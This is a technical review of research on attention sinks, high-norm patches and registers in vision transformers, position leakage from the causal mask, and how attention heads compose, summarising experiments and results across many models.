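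Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, explain why the first token usually becomes an attention sink. The first token attends only to itself, while every later token receives an average of several value vectors. Averages vary less than single vectors, so the first token's attention output has higher variance. In Llama-2-7B, a few feed-forward neurons with unusually large weights respond to this difference and write into a handful of entries in the token's hidden state. To test the explanation, they stopped the token at position 10 from attending to anything before it, and it became a new sink. Amplifying the variance of its attention output had the same effect, but increasing only the output's norm did not.

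Other models produce sinks differently. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) shows that position matters in GPT-2, which adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding. Giving the first position the vector of the second reduced its share of attention from 56% to 2%, but erasing the token there changed almost nothing. In Llama-3.2-1B, the token matters more. When Ruscio and colleagues moved the start token eight places to the right, a sink appeared at its new position, with 92% of the attention in the strongest head. A random uncommon word in the first position drew less than 5%. That result is hard to reconcile with Li's account, in which a lack of averaging should be enough to produce a sink. Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that each component of the GPT-2 mechanism is missing from some other model that still has sinks,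 so there is probably no single mechanism behind all sinks.

### A proof that some tasks require sinks

The same end result from different mechanisms suggests that sinks meet a common need. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves this for a simple task. Each sequence begins with a start token and contains one trigger token at a random later position *j*. At the trigger, the model has to output the average of the tokens so far, leaving out the start token. Everywhere else it has to output zero:

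$$y_i=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{j-1}\displaystyle\sum_{k=2}^{j}x_k & \text{if } i=j,\\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The proof assumes that three entries of each vector mark the token as the start, the trigger or an ordinary token. The other entries hold random content from a continuous distribution, except in the start token, which has no content. The proof also assumes that the model has only attention layers, without residual connections or feed-forward layers, and it measures the model's error as the largest error on any possible input.

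For a single softmax layer, the theorem holds for any positive ε and δ. If the model's error is low enough, with probability at least 1 − δ every position other than the trigger gives the start token an attention weight of at least 1 − ε.

Suppose the head gives some weight to an ordinary token at a position where the output must be zero. The value matrix then has to map that token to nearly zero for a range of possible contents. But at the trigger, the same matrix has to pass those contents on. It can't do both, so the weight has to go to the start token, whose value can be zero without stopping the matrix from passing on the contents of ordinary tokens.

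With several layers, the theorem guarantees only that some layer has a sink at some position. Ran-Milo also constructs a solution without any sink, using ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and does not force the weights to sum to one. As predicted, small trained models developed strong sinks under softmax and none under ReLU. The sink is therefore necessary because softmax weights must sum to one. The theorem applies to a task in which doing nothing is often the right answer, and to much simpler networks than a real language model, so it does not establish that most sinks in real models exist for this reason.

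### Rival accounts of what sinks do

Switching a head off is the best-supported function, but researchers have proposed several others.

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks keep a deep network from mixing information across positions too thoroughly. They changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as *greatest* to *best*, and measured how much the vectors at other positions changed. The effect spread much further when they removed the start token. This is a crude test, because removing the token may disrupt the model in other ways. Their theory also predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts, and they confirmed this in the Llama 3.1 family and in models they trained themselves. This account is compatible with the first, because a head that writes nothing to a position doesn't mix information from other positions into it.

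*Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* (Zhang, Khan and Papyan, 2025) proposes a more active role for sinks, called "catch, tag, release". A sink catches the attention of a group of tokens, the head adds the sink's value to each of them as a tag, and later layers use the tag to find the group again. In one head of Phi-3 Medium with two sinks, the tokens' outputs clustered by the sink they attended to, and the clusters were still visible in the residual stream at layer 17. Zhang and colleagues also construct a two-layer network that uses tagging to average the numbers after a separator. This shows that tagging can solve the task, but not that every solution needs it.

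Their evidence that real models use the tags is indirect. Compressing Phi-3 with methods that destroyed some sinks reduced the benefit of adding examples to a prompt, but compression also changes many other things about the model. They intend their account to describe sinks at later positions and accept that the first-token sink may simply switch heads off.

*Contribution Weights* (2026) argues that sinks in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model actively suppress information. The sink's value vector points against those of meaningful tokens, so adding it cancels part of what those tokens would contribute when they receive weak attention.

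The last account is that sinks gather content from the whole input and pass it on. This account is most popular for models that process images. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites research on vision-language models in which the sink encodes global information that shapes the answer. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) found little sign of this in the models it tested. Removing a sink among the image tokens shifted the attention to the sink in the text and hardly changed the answers.

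### What a probe finds at a sink

Sinks do not seem to gather content that a probe can read. Ruscio and colleagues ran 64 Wikipedia passages on four topics through several language models and trained a linear probe to predict the topic from the vector at each position. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. At the strongest sinks in Qwen-2.5-3B, which drew 95% to 99% of the attention in some head, the probe was right 22% of the time. It was most accurate, at 40% to 42%, at positions in Mistral-7B that drew between 0.3% and 0.6% of the attention.

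The percentages are imprecise because, with 64 passages, chance alone moves a score by about five percentage points. The paper also reports scores of 31% and 34% for the start-token sinks of Llama and Mistral, where the vector is identical for every passage. The probe cannot have learned the topic from that vector, so even a score of 34% does not show that a sink carries content. In another comparison, the paper reports 36% for Qwen's first position. Qwen adds no start token, so that position holds the first word of the passage, which might hint at the topic.

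The causal mask is stronger evidence than the probe because it prevents the first position from gathering content from text or images later in the sequence. The content-gathering account can therefore apply only to sinks at later positions or to models without a causal mask.

### How an empty position can broadcast a signal

The first position contains information about its own token. Ruscio and colleagues tested whether this information reaches the rest of the text in Qwen-2.5-3B. They made 300 prompts that differed only in a randomly chosen first token and recorded the output at position 64 of the heads that attend to the sink. For each head, they took the direction in which this output varied most. In two heads in layer 5, the identity of the first token explained 91% and 86% of the variance along that direction. In a control, random labels explained none.

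These directions held 60% and 34% of the two heads' total variance, respectively, so the first token's identity accounts for at least 55% and 29%. A third head in the same layer reached only 17% along its main direction, and the method did not work for heads in deeper layers. The prompts differed only in their first token, so the experiment shows that these heads can transmit that token's identity but does not measure how much it matters in ordinary text.

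Shi and colleagues found that the first token's vector in Qwen3-4B points in nearly the same direction for different inputs once the massive activations have formed. The two results come from different models and need not conflict, since a vector with a nearly constant direction can still have a small part that depends on the token.

In Llama and Mistral, the first token is always the start token, so its signal is constant and carries no information about the text. It can still affect the computation, because every position that attends to the sink receives some of its value. Suppose the sink's value is (0, 0, 2). A position that gives it a weight of 0.9 receives 1.8 in the third entry, and one that gives it 0.1 receives 0.2. A later head can use this difference to tell the two positions apart. The information comes from the positions that attended, whose queries determined the weights, so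 the sink can tag positions even though its own value carries no information. Ruscio and colleagues show that the constant vector also gives later heads a cue about absolute position.

### Sinks that look alike but work differently

An attention sink can switch a head off or broadcast a shared vector, but an attention map can't distinguish the two because both appear as a bright column. Fesser and colleagues distinguish them by measuring the length of the sink's value vector and the rank of the head's output. A rank close to one means that every position receives the same vector, scaled by that position's own weight. In DINOv2-G, a large image model, most sinks in the early and middle layers had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, as expected if they switch heads off. In deeper layers, many sinks had value vectors of normal length and their heads' outputs had rank close to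 one, as expected if they broadcast a shared vector.

They then intervened on both groups and measured how much the final patch vectors changed. Setting the value of a switch-off sink to zero changed them little, whereas giving it the value of an ordinary patch was disruptive. Setting the value of a broadcast sink to zero changed them a great deal, but replacing it with the value of a sink from a different picture changed them much less than inserting an ordinary patch's value. The vector that broadcast sinks send is thus largely the same for every image, and in the tested heads most of it carries little information about the particular picture, even though an image model has no causal mask to keep that content out.

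### What gated attention changes

If heads use sinks because they lack an off switch, giving them one should make the sinks disappear. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied each head's output $y_i$ by a learned gate:

$$\tilde y_i = y_i \odot \sigma(x_i W_g)$$

Here $x_i$ is the normalised vector at the attending position, $W_g$ is a learned matrix, and σ maps each entry to a value between 0 and 1. When the gate is near zero, the head outputs almost nothing, even without a sink. The table compares versions of a 15-billion-parameter model. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

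| Type of gate | Attention to first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| On each head's output | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| On the output, shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| On the values, before mixing | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| On the output, but the same for every input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
| On the output, but never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

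The last row strongly supports the idea that heads use sinks to switch themselves off, because a gate that cannot close leaves the sink almost intact. The gate on the values removed most of the massive activation but left nearly two thirds of the attention on the first token, which shows that a sink can persist without massive activations. Gating also helped with long texts. After Qiu and colleagues extended a model's context to 128,000 tokens, the gated version scored 59 on a long-context benchmark and the ungated one scored 32.

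In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, Kim, Shin and Park (2026) report that the production model Qwen3-Next uses this kind of gate. In a smaller Qwen model, they found that the patterns most aligned with sink attention kept 74% of their strength after gating, compared with 95% for the least aligned.

A lighter remedy gives each head an extra learned score that is included in the softmax but corresponds to no token. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) tested this and found that the extra slot became the attention sink in some heads, while others kept using the first token. MiniMax left it out of the final design.

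Removing one kind of sink may increase the other. When Fesser and colleagues trained an image model with gates, switch-off sinks fell from 0.25 per image to zero, but broadcast sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80. Adding a separate pathway for shared information, with a penalty on sharing it through attention, reduced broadcast sinks to 0.53. In DINOv2-G, extra blank tokens, known as registers, received most of the attention that had gone to the sinks, but they acted as both kinds of sink themselves. The language-model results cover only attention and activations, so they don't show whether gated language models also broadcast more. A low share of attention on the first token therefore doesn't prove that a model has stopped sending a shared signal.

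### Sinks in diffusion models

Diffusion language models are a useful comparison because they have no causal mask. They start from a masked or noisy sequence and revise all positions together over many steps. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that these models have sinks too, but that they move between steps and often settle on meaningful or structural tokens. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (Myrzakhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this movement in the diffusion models LLaDA and Dream. The variance of the sink's position during generation was orders of magnitude larger than in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and the sinks tended to drift from early positions to later ones.

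Diffusion models also depend less on any particular sink. Masking the sinks did little harm in the 2025 study. Myrzakhan and colleagues gave sink positions less influence when they chose which weights to delete from LLaDA. With half the weights deleted, average benchmark accuracy was 53.2%, slightly above the 52.7% for the standard method.

Models still seem to need a harmless target for attention. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) found that the moving sink consistently has the smallest norm in the sequence, and that models improve when a dedicated token in a fixed place takes its role. But without a causal mask, a sink in the middle of a sequence can attend to all the tokens around it, so the architecture no longer guarantees that it holds no information from them. The 2025 study leaves open what information such sinks store.

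*Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) suppressed the sinks, the positions that received the most attention, in text-to-image diffusion models. This changed the images' appearance about six times as much as masking an equal number of random positions, but the images still matched their prompts.

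## Image patches that store information about the whole image

An attention sink in an image model can hold information about the whole picture, because there is no causal mask to prevent it. A vision transformer cuts a picture into a grid of square patches. For example, a 224 × 224 pixel picture becomes 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. A learned linear map turns each patch's pixels into a vector, and the model adds a vector for the patch's place in the grid. It also puts an extra token, [CLS], in front of the patches. [CLS] starts as the same learned vector for every picture, collects information from the patches through attention, and ends as the model's summary of the picture. *Thicker and Quicker* (2025) points out that this reserves only one of the 197 positions for information about the whole picture.

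Software that outlines objects or estimates depth uses the patch vectors instead and works best if each vector describes its own part of the picture. The architecture doesn't enforce this, because in every layer each patch can attend to [CLS] and to every other patch. Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, add that most models process [CLS] and the patches with the same weights, despite their different roles.

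### High-norm patches and registers

In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found patch vectors that no longer described their own part of the image. They studied DINOv2, a family of image models that Meta trained without labels. In the largest model, most patch vectors had a norm (length) below 100 at the output, but 2.37% had a norm above 150. These high-norm patches were mostly in uniform background areas and looked much like their neighbours, so the model could overwrite their vectors without losing much information. They emerged around layer 15 of 40, only after the first third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes.

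Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes on one patch vector per image to find out what information the patches contained. The table shows the probes' accuracy.

| What the probe predicts | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch | [CLS] |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patch's own position | 41.7% | 22.8% | not tested |
| Object class (ImageNet) | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Model of car | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |
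| Type of aircraft | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Species of bird | 18.6% | 84.9% | 91.3% |

A single high-norm patch was nearly as informative about the make of a car as the summary token. It was also worse than an ordinary patch for reconstructing its own pixels, with an error of 25.2 compared with 18.4. The gap between high-norm and ordinary patches is small on ImageNet, perhaps because many ordinary patches in those pictures show part of the object.

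Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* and found a wider gap on ImageNet, 68% against 50%. They found gaps of about ten points in two smaller models, OpenCLIP-B and DeiT3-M. In PVT, which merges patches as depth increases, high-norm patches did worse than ordinary ones at classification, so a high norm does not reliably indicate image-level information in every architecture.

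Whether a patch becomes high-norm depends on more than its own content. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) cropped each picture twice, shifting the second crop by one patch, and compared the patches that both crops shared. In CLIP-L/14, a model trained to match pictures with captions, [CLS] attention to high-norm patches moved by an average of 4.4 patches, while its attention to the other patches moved by only 1.3. The pixels in the shared patches were identical, so the difference must come from their surroundings or their place in the grid.

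Darcet and colleagues concluded that large models reuse redundant patches as working memory. To prevent this, they added registers, the blank tokens that also absorbed attention in the sink experiments. A register starts as a learned vector and takes part in attention like any other token. The model discards it at the end, so it affects the output only through the other tokens. In models trained with registers, the patches no longer had high norms. On one benchmark, a method for finding objects without labels located 55.4% of them correctly using DINOv2's features with registers, up from 35.3% without them. With OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, registers lowered the score slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%.

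### How the patches change, layer by layer

Registers provide another place to store image-level information, but they don't explain how it enters the patches. In *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026) trace it to [CLS] readout, which is the attention from patches to [CLS]. They ran 100 photographs through the 24-layer DINOv2-L and distinguished affected patches from ordinary background patches and patches that showed an object. They counted a patch as affected if it contained only background but received more attention from [CLS] in the final layer than any object patch did.

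The affected patches changed in three steps:

1. Around layers 13 to 15, they began to attend strongly to [CLS]. The weight peaked at 0.40 in layer 15.
2. Around layer 17, their norms rose sharply.
3. Around layers 18 to 20, [CLS] began to concentrate its own attention on them.

The third step, unlike the first two, is partly a result of how Ma and colleagues chose the patches. They propose that the steps form a loop, in which patches that come to resemble [CLS] attract more of its attention and feed the same information back to it.

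*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid et al., 2025) had already located the second step. In DINOv2-L, the norms jump in the feed-forward block of layer 17, where fewer than 25 neurons are unusually active at the affected patches. When Jiang, Dravid and colleagues copied the activity of such neurons to another patch and set it to zero elsewhere, the high norm moved to that patch. The content that a patch takes from [CLS] may help to activate these neurons, which would connect the two findings, but neither paper tests that link directly.

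### The dose-response experiment

One event preceding another doesn't show that it caused it, so Ma and colleagues limited the readout and measured what happened later. For patch *i*, let $A_{iC}$ be the attention weight on [CLS] and $A_{ij}$ the weight on patch *j*. With a cap of Ω, the new weights are

$$\tilde A_{iC}=\min(A_{iC},\Omega),\qquad \tilde A_{ij}=A_{ij}\,\frac{1-\tilde A_{iC}}{1-A_{iC}}.$$

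For example, a patch that gives [CLS] a weight of 0.4 has 0.6 left for the other patches. A cap of 0.1 raises that remainder to 0.9, so each of the other weights becomes 1.5 times as large. The cap applied in every layer, and the attention from [CLS] to the patches could still change.

| Cap on patch-to-[CLS] attention | Norm, affected patches | Norm, ordinary background | [CLS] attention to affected patches |
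|---|---|---|---|
| None | 523 | 54 | 0.286 |
| 0.3 | 354 | 53 | 0.247 |
| 0.2 | 289 | 52 | 0.216 |
| 0.1 | 173 | 50 | 0.139 |
| 0 (blocked) | 124 | 49 | 0.115 |

Each tighter cap reduced both effects. Complete blocking cut the mean norm by 76% and the attention from [CLS] by about 60%, with that attention shifting to object patches and ordinary background. The graded response is good evidence that readout is a cause, as is the drop of less than 10% in the other patches' norms. General damage to the model is therefore an unlikely explanation.

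Readout is only part of the cause in this model. With the path fully blocked, the affected patches still had two and a half times the norm of ordinary background patches. Information about the object can also reach a background patch directly from the object's patches, and the cap does not block that route.

The size of the effect also depends on the model. In the 40-layer DINOv2-g, blocking cut the norm from 478 to 53, close to that of ordinary patches. In OpenCLIP-L, the norm fell only from 109 to 89, and the attention from [CLS] dropped by 10%. Ma and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how the models were trained.

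### How fast patches come to resemble [CLS]

Ma and colleagues also prove a bound for a simplified transformer. Let $h_i^\ell$ be the vector of patch *i* at layer ℓ and $h_C^\ell$ the vector of [CLS]. The relative deviation is the largest distance between any patch and [CLS], divided by the length of [CLS]:

$$\rho_\ell=\frac{\max_i\lVert h_i^\ell-h_C^\ell\rVert}{\lVert h_C^\ell\rVert}.$$

If every patch gives [CLS] a weight of at least ε in every layer, then

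$$\rho_{\ell+1}\le\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)\rho_\ell.$$

In the simplified model, attention returns the [CLS] vector unchanged and the residual connection adds it to itself, so [CLS] doubles in length at each layer. Each patch's new difference from [CLS] is its old difference plus a weighted mix of all the patches' differences. The weights in that mix sum to at most 1 − ε, so the largest difference grows by a factor of at most 2 − ε. Relative to the length of [CLS], the largest difference is therefore multiplied by at most 1 − ε/2 at each layer, which gives the bound.

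With a readout share of 0.2, the deviation shrinks to at most 90% of its previous value at each layer. After ten layers, it is at most 0.9^10, or about 35%, of its initial value. With a share of 0.4, that limit would be about 11%.

These rates do not carry over to real models. The proof leaves out feed-forward layers, normalisation and the learned matrices that transform values. It also assumes that [CLS] never changes direction, although [CLS] is meant to take in information from the patches. Normalisation is a serious omission because Marouani and colleagues found that the normalisation step before attention pushes [CLS] and patch vectors apart, often until they are nearly perpendicular. The bound also applies equally to all patches, but only a few patches in a real image are affected. As Ma and colleagues acknowledge, it does not explain why those patches are affected or why their norms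 grow so large.

### Comparing the remedies

Trained registers require training a new model. Jiang and colleagues avoid this with test-time registers. They add an empty token to an already trained model and redirect the activity of the norm-raising neurons to it. When those neurons were switched off instead, OpenCLIP lost about 20% of its accuracy on ImageNet, so the model evidently relies on the large activations, even if they don't have to be in the image patches.

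Ma and colleagues offer three remedies that restrict the readout instead. Masking blocks the readout in every layer without changing the weights. Weight repair adds a correction to masking. It uses 500 pictures to find directions in which [CLS] content regularly passes through the value matrices, then removes those components from the patches' values in selected layers. Fine-tuning trains the whole model further, with a penalty when a few patches attend to [CLS] far more than the rest.

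The first two columns below give the percentage of images in which a method without labels located an object correctly. The last column gives the average overlap between predicted and true regions when OpenCLIP labels every pixel.

| Remedy | DINOv2-L, objects found | DINOv2-g, objects found | OpenCLIP-L, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1% | 52.4% | 33.4% |
| Trained registers | 65.6% | 64.8% | not available |
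| Test-time register | 64.6% | 62.2% | 35.1% |
| Masking | 61.7% | 62.1% | 40.5% |
| Weight repair | 66.3% | 65.3% | 43.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 65.7% | not tested | 45.1% |

Weight repair matches trained registers on DINOv2 without retraining. Differences of a point or less mean little, because each object-discovery score is the best from a range of settings. Masking alone recovers only part of the loss in DINOv2-L, probably because the weights were trained with the readout unmasked. Fine-tuning gives the best results on OpenCLIP, but some of the gain may come from the ten extra passes through a set of captioned pictures.

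Nobody in these comparisons trained a model from scratch with the readout blocked, so it is still unknown whether high-norm patches would then form in some other way. Marouani and colleagues changed the architecture before training but kept the readout. They gave [CLS] and the patches separate normalisation weights, and separate query, key and value matrices in the early layers. This improved segmentation by about two points and increased the parameter count by 8%.

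### Leakage without high norms

The OpenCLIP results show that the norm is a poor measure of how much local information a patch has lost. Masking lowered the norm of the affected patches by only 18% but improved segmentation by seven points. A test-time register, which removes the high norms from the patches entirely, improved segmentation by less than two points.

Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, reach a similar conclusion by a different method. They measured how often the patch most similar to [CLS] lies inside the box around the pictured object. This score was 42.7% for a standard vision transformer and 68.4% for ResNet, an older type of network without attention. Adding registers removed the high norms, but the score was still only 41.5%. The bias towards the background was present from the start of training, long before high norms appear in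 DINOv2. When they restricted attention to small windows in every layer of a smaller model, the score rose from 50.1% to 59.8%, but classification accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%. Some of the mixing that blurs the patches therefore helps the model to recognise objects.

*DINOv3* (2025), the report on DINOv2's successor, describes patch outputs that grow steadily more similar to [CLS] as training continues, a problem it distinguishes from the high-norm one. Its remedy, Gram anchoring, keeps the similarities between pairs of patches close to those in an earlier version of the model. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) found that a variant of Gram anchoring had mixed effects on whether a probe could recover a patch's local appearance, depending on model size.

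Registers can also make a model harder to interpret. Users often treat the attention from [CLS] to the patches as a map of what the model's summary depends on. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, tested this by restricting [CLS] to attend only to patches in the last layer. In small DINOv2 models with registers, the summary was nearly the same as the normal one. In the largest, it was very different. For one example picture, the two summaries had a cosine similarity of −0.009, so they were practically unrelated. The attention map for that picture looked clean, but most of the information in the summary came from the registers. The largest model without registers has a similar problem, because the residual connection carries an almost finished summary into the last layer.

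### Whether registers and high-norm patches hold the same information

If registers take over the role of high-norm patches, the two should contain similar information, and probes support this. In DINOv2-L, Jiang and colleagues predicted the ImageNet class with 84.5% accuracy from a high-norm patch, 83.1% from a trained register, and 73.3% from a patch at the centre of the picture.

Both kinds of token look almost identical from one picture to the next, but this need not contradict the probe results. Lappe and Giese found an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between different pictures for the register with the highest norm. A few huge entries dominate that comparison, as in the sinks of language models. The normalisation before attention shrinks those entries, so the smaller ones can still carry information about the picture.

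In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (October 2026), Varma, Rufail and colleagues reported that registers and high-norm patches encode different things. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that break a vector into a few simpler features, on layer 8 of DINOv2-Small. The features from registers corresponded mostly to high-level concepts, and those from high-norm patches to background and texture. Removing the five most active register features reduced the similarity between the model's original and altered representations by 48%, compared with 0.3% for the five most active patch features.

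This result is weak evidence about the patches that Darcet and colleagues discovered, because DINOv2-Small doesn't have them. Varma and colleagues took the 2.37% of patches with the highest norms, a cutoff that selects some patches in any model. Baxevanakis and colleagues had found that this model's highest-norm patches predict the class about as well as ordinary patches (57.0% against 55.6%). The 48% figure is also hard to interpret, since removing the five least active register features did almost the same damage (47%). Varma and colleagues attribute this to a threshold, because replacing one of the four registers with its average value changed almost nothing, but replacing two caused a collapse. The autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction of the registers may also have contributed. The experiment would be more informative in DINOv2-L or DINOv2-g, where high-norm patches form.

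## What attention heads pick up beyond the tokens they attend to

An attention map can show that an image patch attends to [CLS], but not what the patch gets from it. Maps of text models have the same limit. A head may not copy the token at a position it weights heavily, and a token with a tiny weight may still influence the head, although analysts often assume otherwise.

### Vectors that already contain other tokens

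After the first layer, every vector a head reads is already a mixture. In *InversionView*, Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) show how much the content of such a vector can differ from its label. They trained a transformer with two layers and one head per layer to count letters. For the input *vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:* the right answer is 8, because *v* occurs eight times before the bar. The model answered 99.5% of test inputs correctly.

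In the first layer, the *v* after the bar attends to the earlier *v*s. In the second layer, the colon attends almost entirely to the *v* after the bar. The second-layer head mostly copies the count, although an analyst who saw only its attention map would conclude that it copies the letter *v*.

To find this out, Huang and colleagues looked for other inputs that produce nearly the same vector. If $z$ is the vector under study and $f(x)$ the vector that input *x* produces at the same place in the network, they collect the set

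$$B=\{x : D(f(x),z)\le\varepsilon\},$$

where *D* is the distance between the two vectors divided by the length of *z*, and ε is 0.1. A property that all inputs in the set share is encoded in the vector, and a property that varies freely among them is not. A second network, trained to reconstruct inputs from vectors, proposes candidates, and the original model then checks the distance of each one. For the colon's head, inputs with the same count but a different letter produced nearly the same vector, while a different count moved it much further. Patching confirmed the route. When one letter before the bar changed, swapping in the new output of either head accounted for almost the whole change in the answer.

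Tracing attention back through both layers would lead from the colon to the letters before the bar, but it wouldn't show whether information about their identity, positions or number had reached the colon.

### Inference from a missing connection

Huang and colleagues report a second result, which mixing cannot explain because it occurs in the first layer, where each vector still holds only its own token and position. They trained another two-layer model, with four heads per layer, to add three-digit numbers. At the equals sign, one first-layer head supplies the carry from the tens to the hundreds. For one input, this head gave nearly all its attention to a single tens digit, an 8, yet its output also contained information about the other tens digit. In all the inputs that produced nearly the same output, that other digit was between 4 and 8, large enough to cause a carry. When Huang and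 colleagues constructed inputs with a smaller digit there, the head attended to that digit too, which made the output very different.

Suppose, in a simplified version, that the head gives the 8 a score of 5. It gives the other digit a score of 0 if that digit is 4 or more, and 5 if it is smaller. Since *e*^5 is about 148, softmax puts 99% of the weight on the 8 when the other digit is at least 4, and splits the weight evenly when it is smaller. So if the output is almost purely the 8's value vector, the other digit must be at least 4. This information passes through the unattended digit's key, which affects the weights, and not through its value.

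The apostrophe head that Barbero and colleagues described in Gemma 7B allows the same inference. When it attends to the start token, its nearly empty output indicates that the previous token was not an apostrophe. Nobody knows how much information large models pass on this way. Huang and colleagues illustrate the effect with one input to a tiny network, which is enough to show that an attention weight near zero doesn't rule out influence.

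### Position information from the causal mask

A head's weights depend on its position in the text even if it treats all tokens alike. Count positions from 0. If a head at position *i* gives every permitted position the same score, softmax divides the weight equally among *i* + 1 positions:

$$a_{ij}=\frac{1}{i+1}\quad\text{for } j\le i.$$

When a head attends uniformly to the current token and all earlier ones, each token's weight is 1/4 at position 3 and 1/100 at position 99, so the weight reveals the absolute position exactly. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) uses this uniform pattern to disable heads because it removes all dependence on content. A head disabled this way still has different weights at every position.

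Attention weights affect the residual stream only through the value vectors they average. If all value vectors were the same, their average would carry no information about position. But suppose the start token's value has a 1 in an entry where all other tokens have a 0. At position *i*, a head that attends equally to every token so far then writes 1/(*i* + 1) into that entry, and later layers can work out the position from it. The signal is precise only near the beginning, because the entry differs by 0.009 between positions 9 and 10 but by only 0.0001 between positions 99 and 100.

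Most current language models use a rotary encoding, which is supposed to reveal only relative position. It rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, so that their match depends only on the distance *i* − *j*. If *f*(*i* − *j*) is the resulting score, the attention weight is

$$a_{ij}=\frac{e^{f(i-j)}}{\sum_{d=0}^{i}e^{f(d)}}.$$

The numerator of the softmax depends only on the distance between tokens, but the denominator gains a term at each later position. The causal mask therefore brings back the absolute position that the rotary encoding leaves out. The queries and keys can also contain absolute position before the rotation, if earlier layers have written it into the residual stream.

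Ruscio and colleagues tried to measure both routes on 64 Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens. For each head, they sampled 4,000 pairs of positions and fitted two regressions to its attention. The baseline has a separate free parameter for every distance, so it captures whatever relative position can explain on average. The full regression adds *i* and *j* themselves. They define leakage as the gain in explained variance:

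$$\Delta R^2=R^2_{\text{full}}-R^2_{\text{base}}.$$

To separate the two routes, they removed the mask from the trained models, so that every position attended to all 256 positions and the softmax denominator had the same number of terms everywhere. They attribute the leakage that remained to the residual stream and the leakage that disappeared to the mask.

| | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Mistral-7B |
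|---|---|---|---|
| Mean leakage with the mask | 0.0143 | 0.0153 | 0.0182 |
| Mean leakage without the mask | 0.0051 | 0.0014 | 0.0022 |
| Residual stream's share, from these means | 35% | 9% | 12% |
| Residual stream's share, first five positions only | 39% | 20% | 51% |
| Residual stream's share, averaged over layers | 62% | 21% | 66% |

In Qwen, the mask accounts for most of the leakage in every calculation. In Mistral, the residual stream's share ranges from 12% to 66%, depending on how the results are averaged. In the last row, a layer with hardly any leakage counts as much as a layer with a lot. The table is therefore better evidence that both routes exist than it is for any particular split between them.

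The effect is also small in an average head, where absolute position explains less than 2% of the variance beyond what distance explains, but the figure is 24% in the most affected head of Mistral. Most of the leakage occurs at the start of the text. In Llama-3.2-3B, it falls from 0.296 at the first five positions to 0.003 beyond position 200. Ruscio and colleagues did not establish how much this leakage affects the models' answers.

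The split assumes additivity, meaning that removing the mask takes away the mask's part of the leakage and leaves the other part unchanged. But these models were trained with the mask, and removing it changes the vectors that every later layer receives. In Llama and Mistral, leakage at positions 5 to 11 was slightly higher without the mask, which would give the mask a negative share, though the differences are within the statistical error. The paper's indirect support for additivity is that two ways of disabling the rotary encoding increase leakage by similar factors, but in Qwen those factors were 3.2 and 2.4.

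The measure's definition also poses a difficulty, because Ruscio and colleagues describe the regressions as fits to the scores before softmax, whereas the mask changes the denominator inside softmax. On that description, removing the mask could affect the measure only indirectly, by changing the vectors that later layers receive.

Some of the position information in the residual stream comes from the start token. With the mask removed from Llama-3.2-3B, replacing the start token's embedding with a random token's reduced leakage at the first five positions by 40%. Attempts to trace leakage to particular heads failed. In Llama-3.2-1B, disabling the 52 heads that attend most to the sink reduced leakage by 8%, while disabling 52 random heads reduced it by 17%.

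### How heads build on each other

All heads write to the same residual stream, and heads in later layers read what earlier heads wrote. Elhage and colleagues call this composition and distinguish three forms. In query composition, earlier output at the attending position changes the query, and therefore which positions match it. In key composition, earlier output at a source position changes that position's key, and therefore whether it matches the query. In value composition, earlier output at a source position changes its value, and therefore what the later head copies.

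One circuit in GPT-2 Small uses all three. Given *When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to*, the model predicts *Mary*. In 2022 Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads. Simplified, the main steps are:

1. A head copies the first *John* into the position after it. An induction head at the second *John* then finds that position through its key.
2. The induction head writes the location of the first *John* into the vector of the second *John*. A head at the final *to* copies this as part of its value.
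3. The copied information changes the queries of the name-mover heads, which attend less to *John* and more to *Mary*, and copy *Mary* to the output.

Huang and colleagues applied their method to all 26 heads, and their interpretation differed from Wang's for only three. Head 7.3 (layer 7, head 3) performs the second step, and at the final *to* it attends to the second *John*. Inputs that produced nearly the same output from this head had different names, but the repeated name always appeared in the same order relative to the other one. So the head attends to the second *John* but passes on whether the first *John* came before or after the other name.

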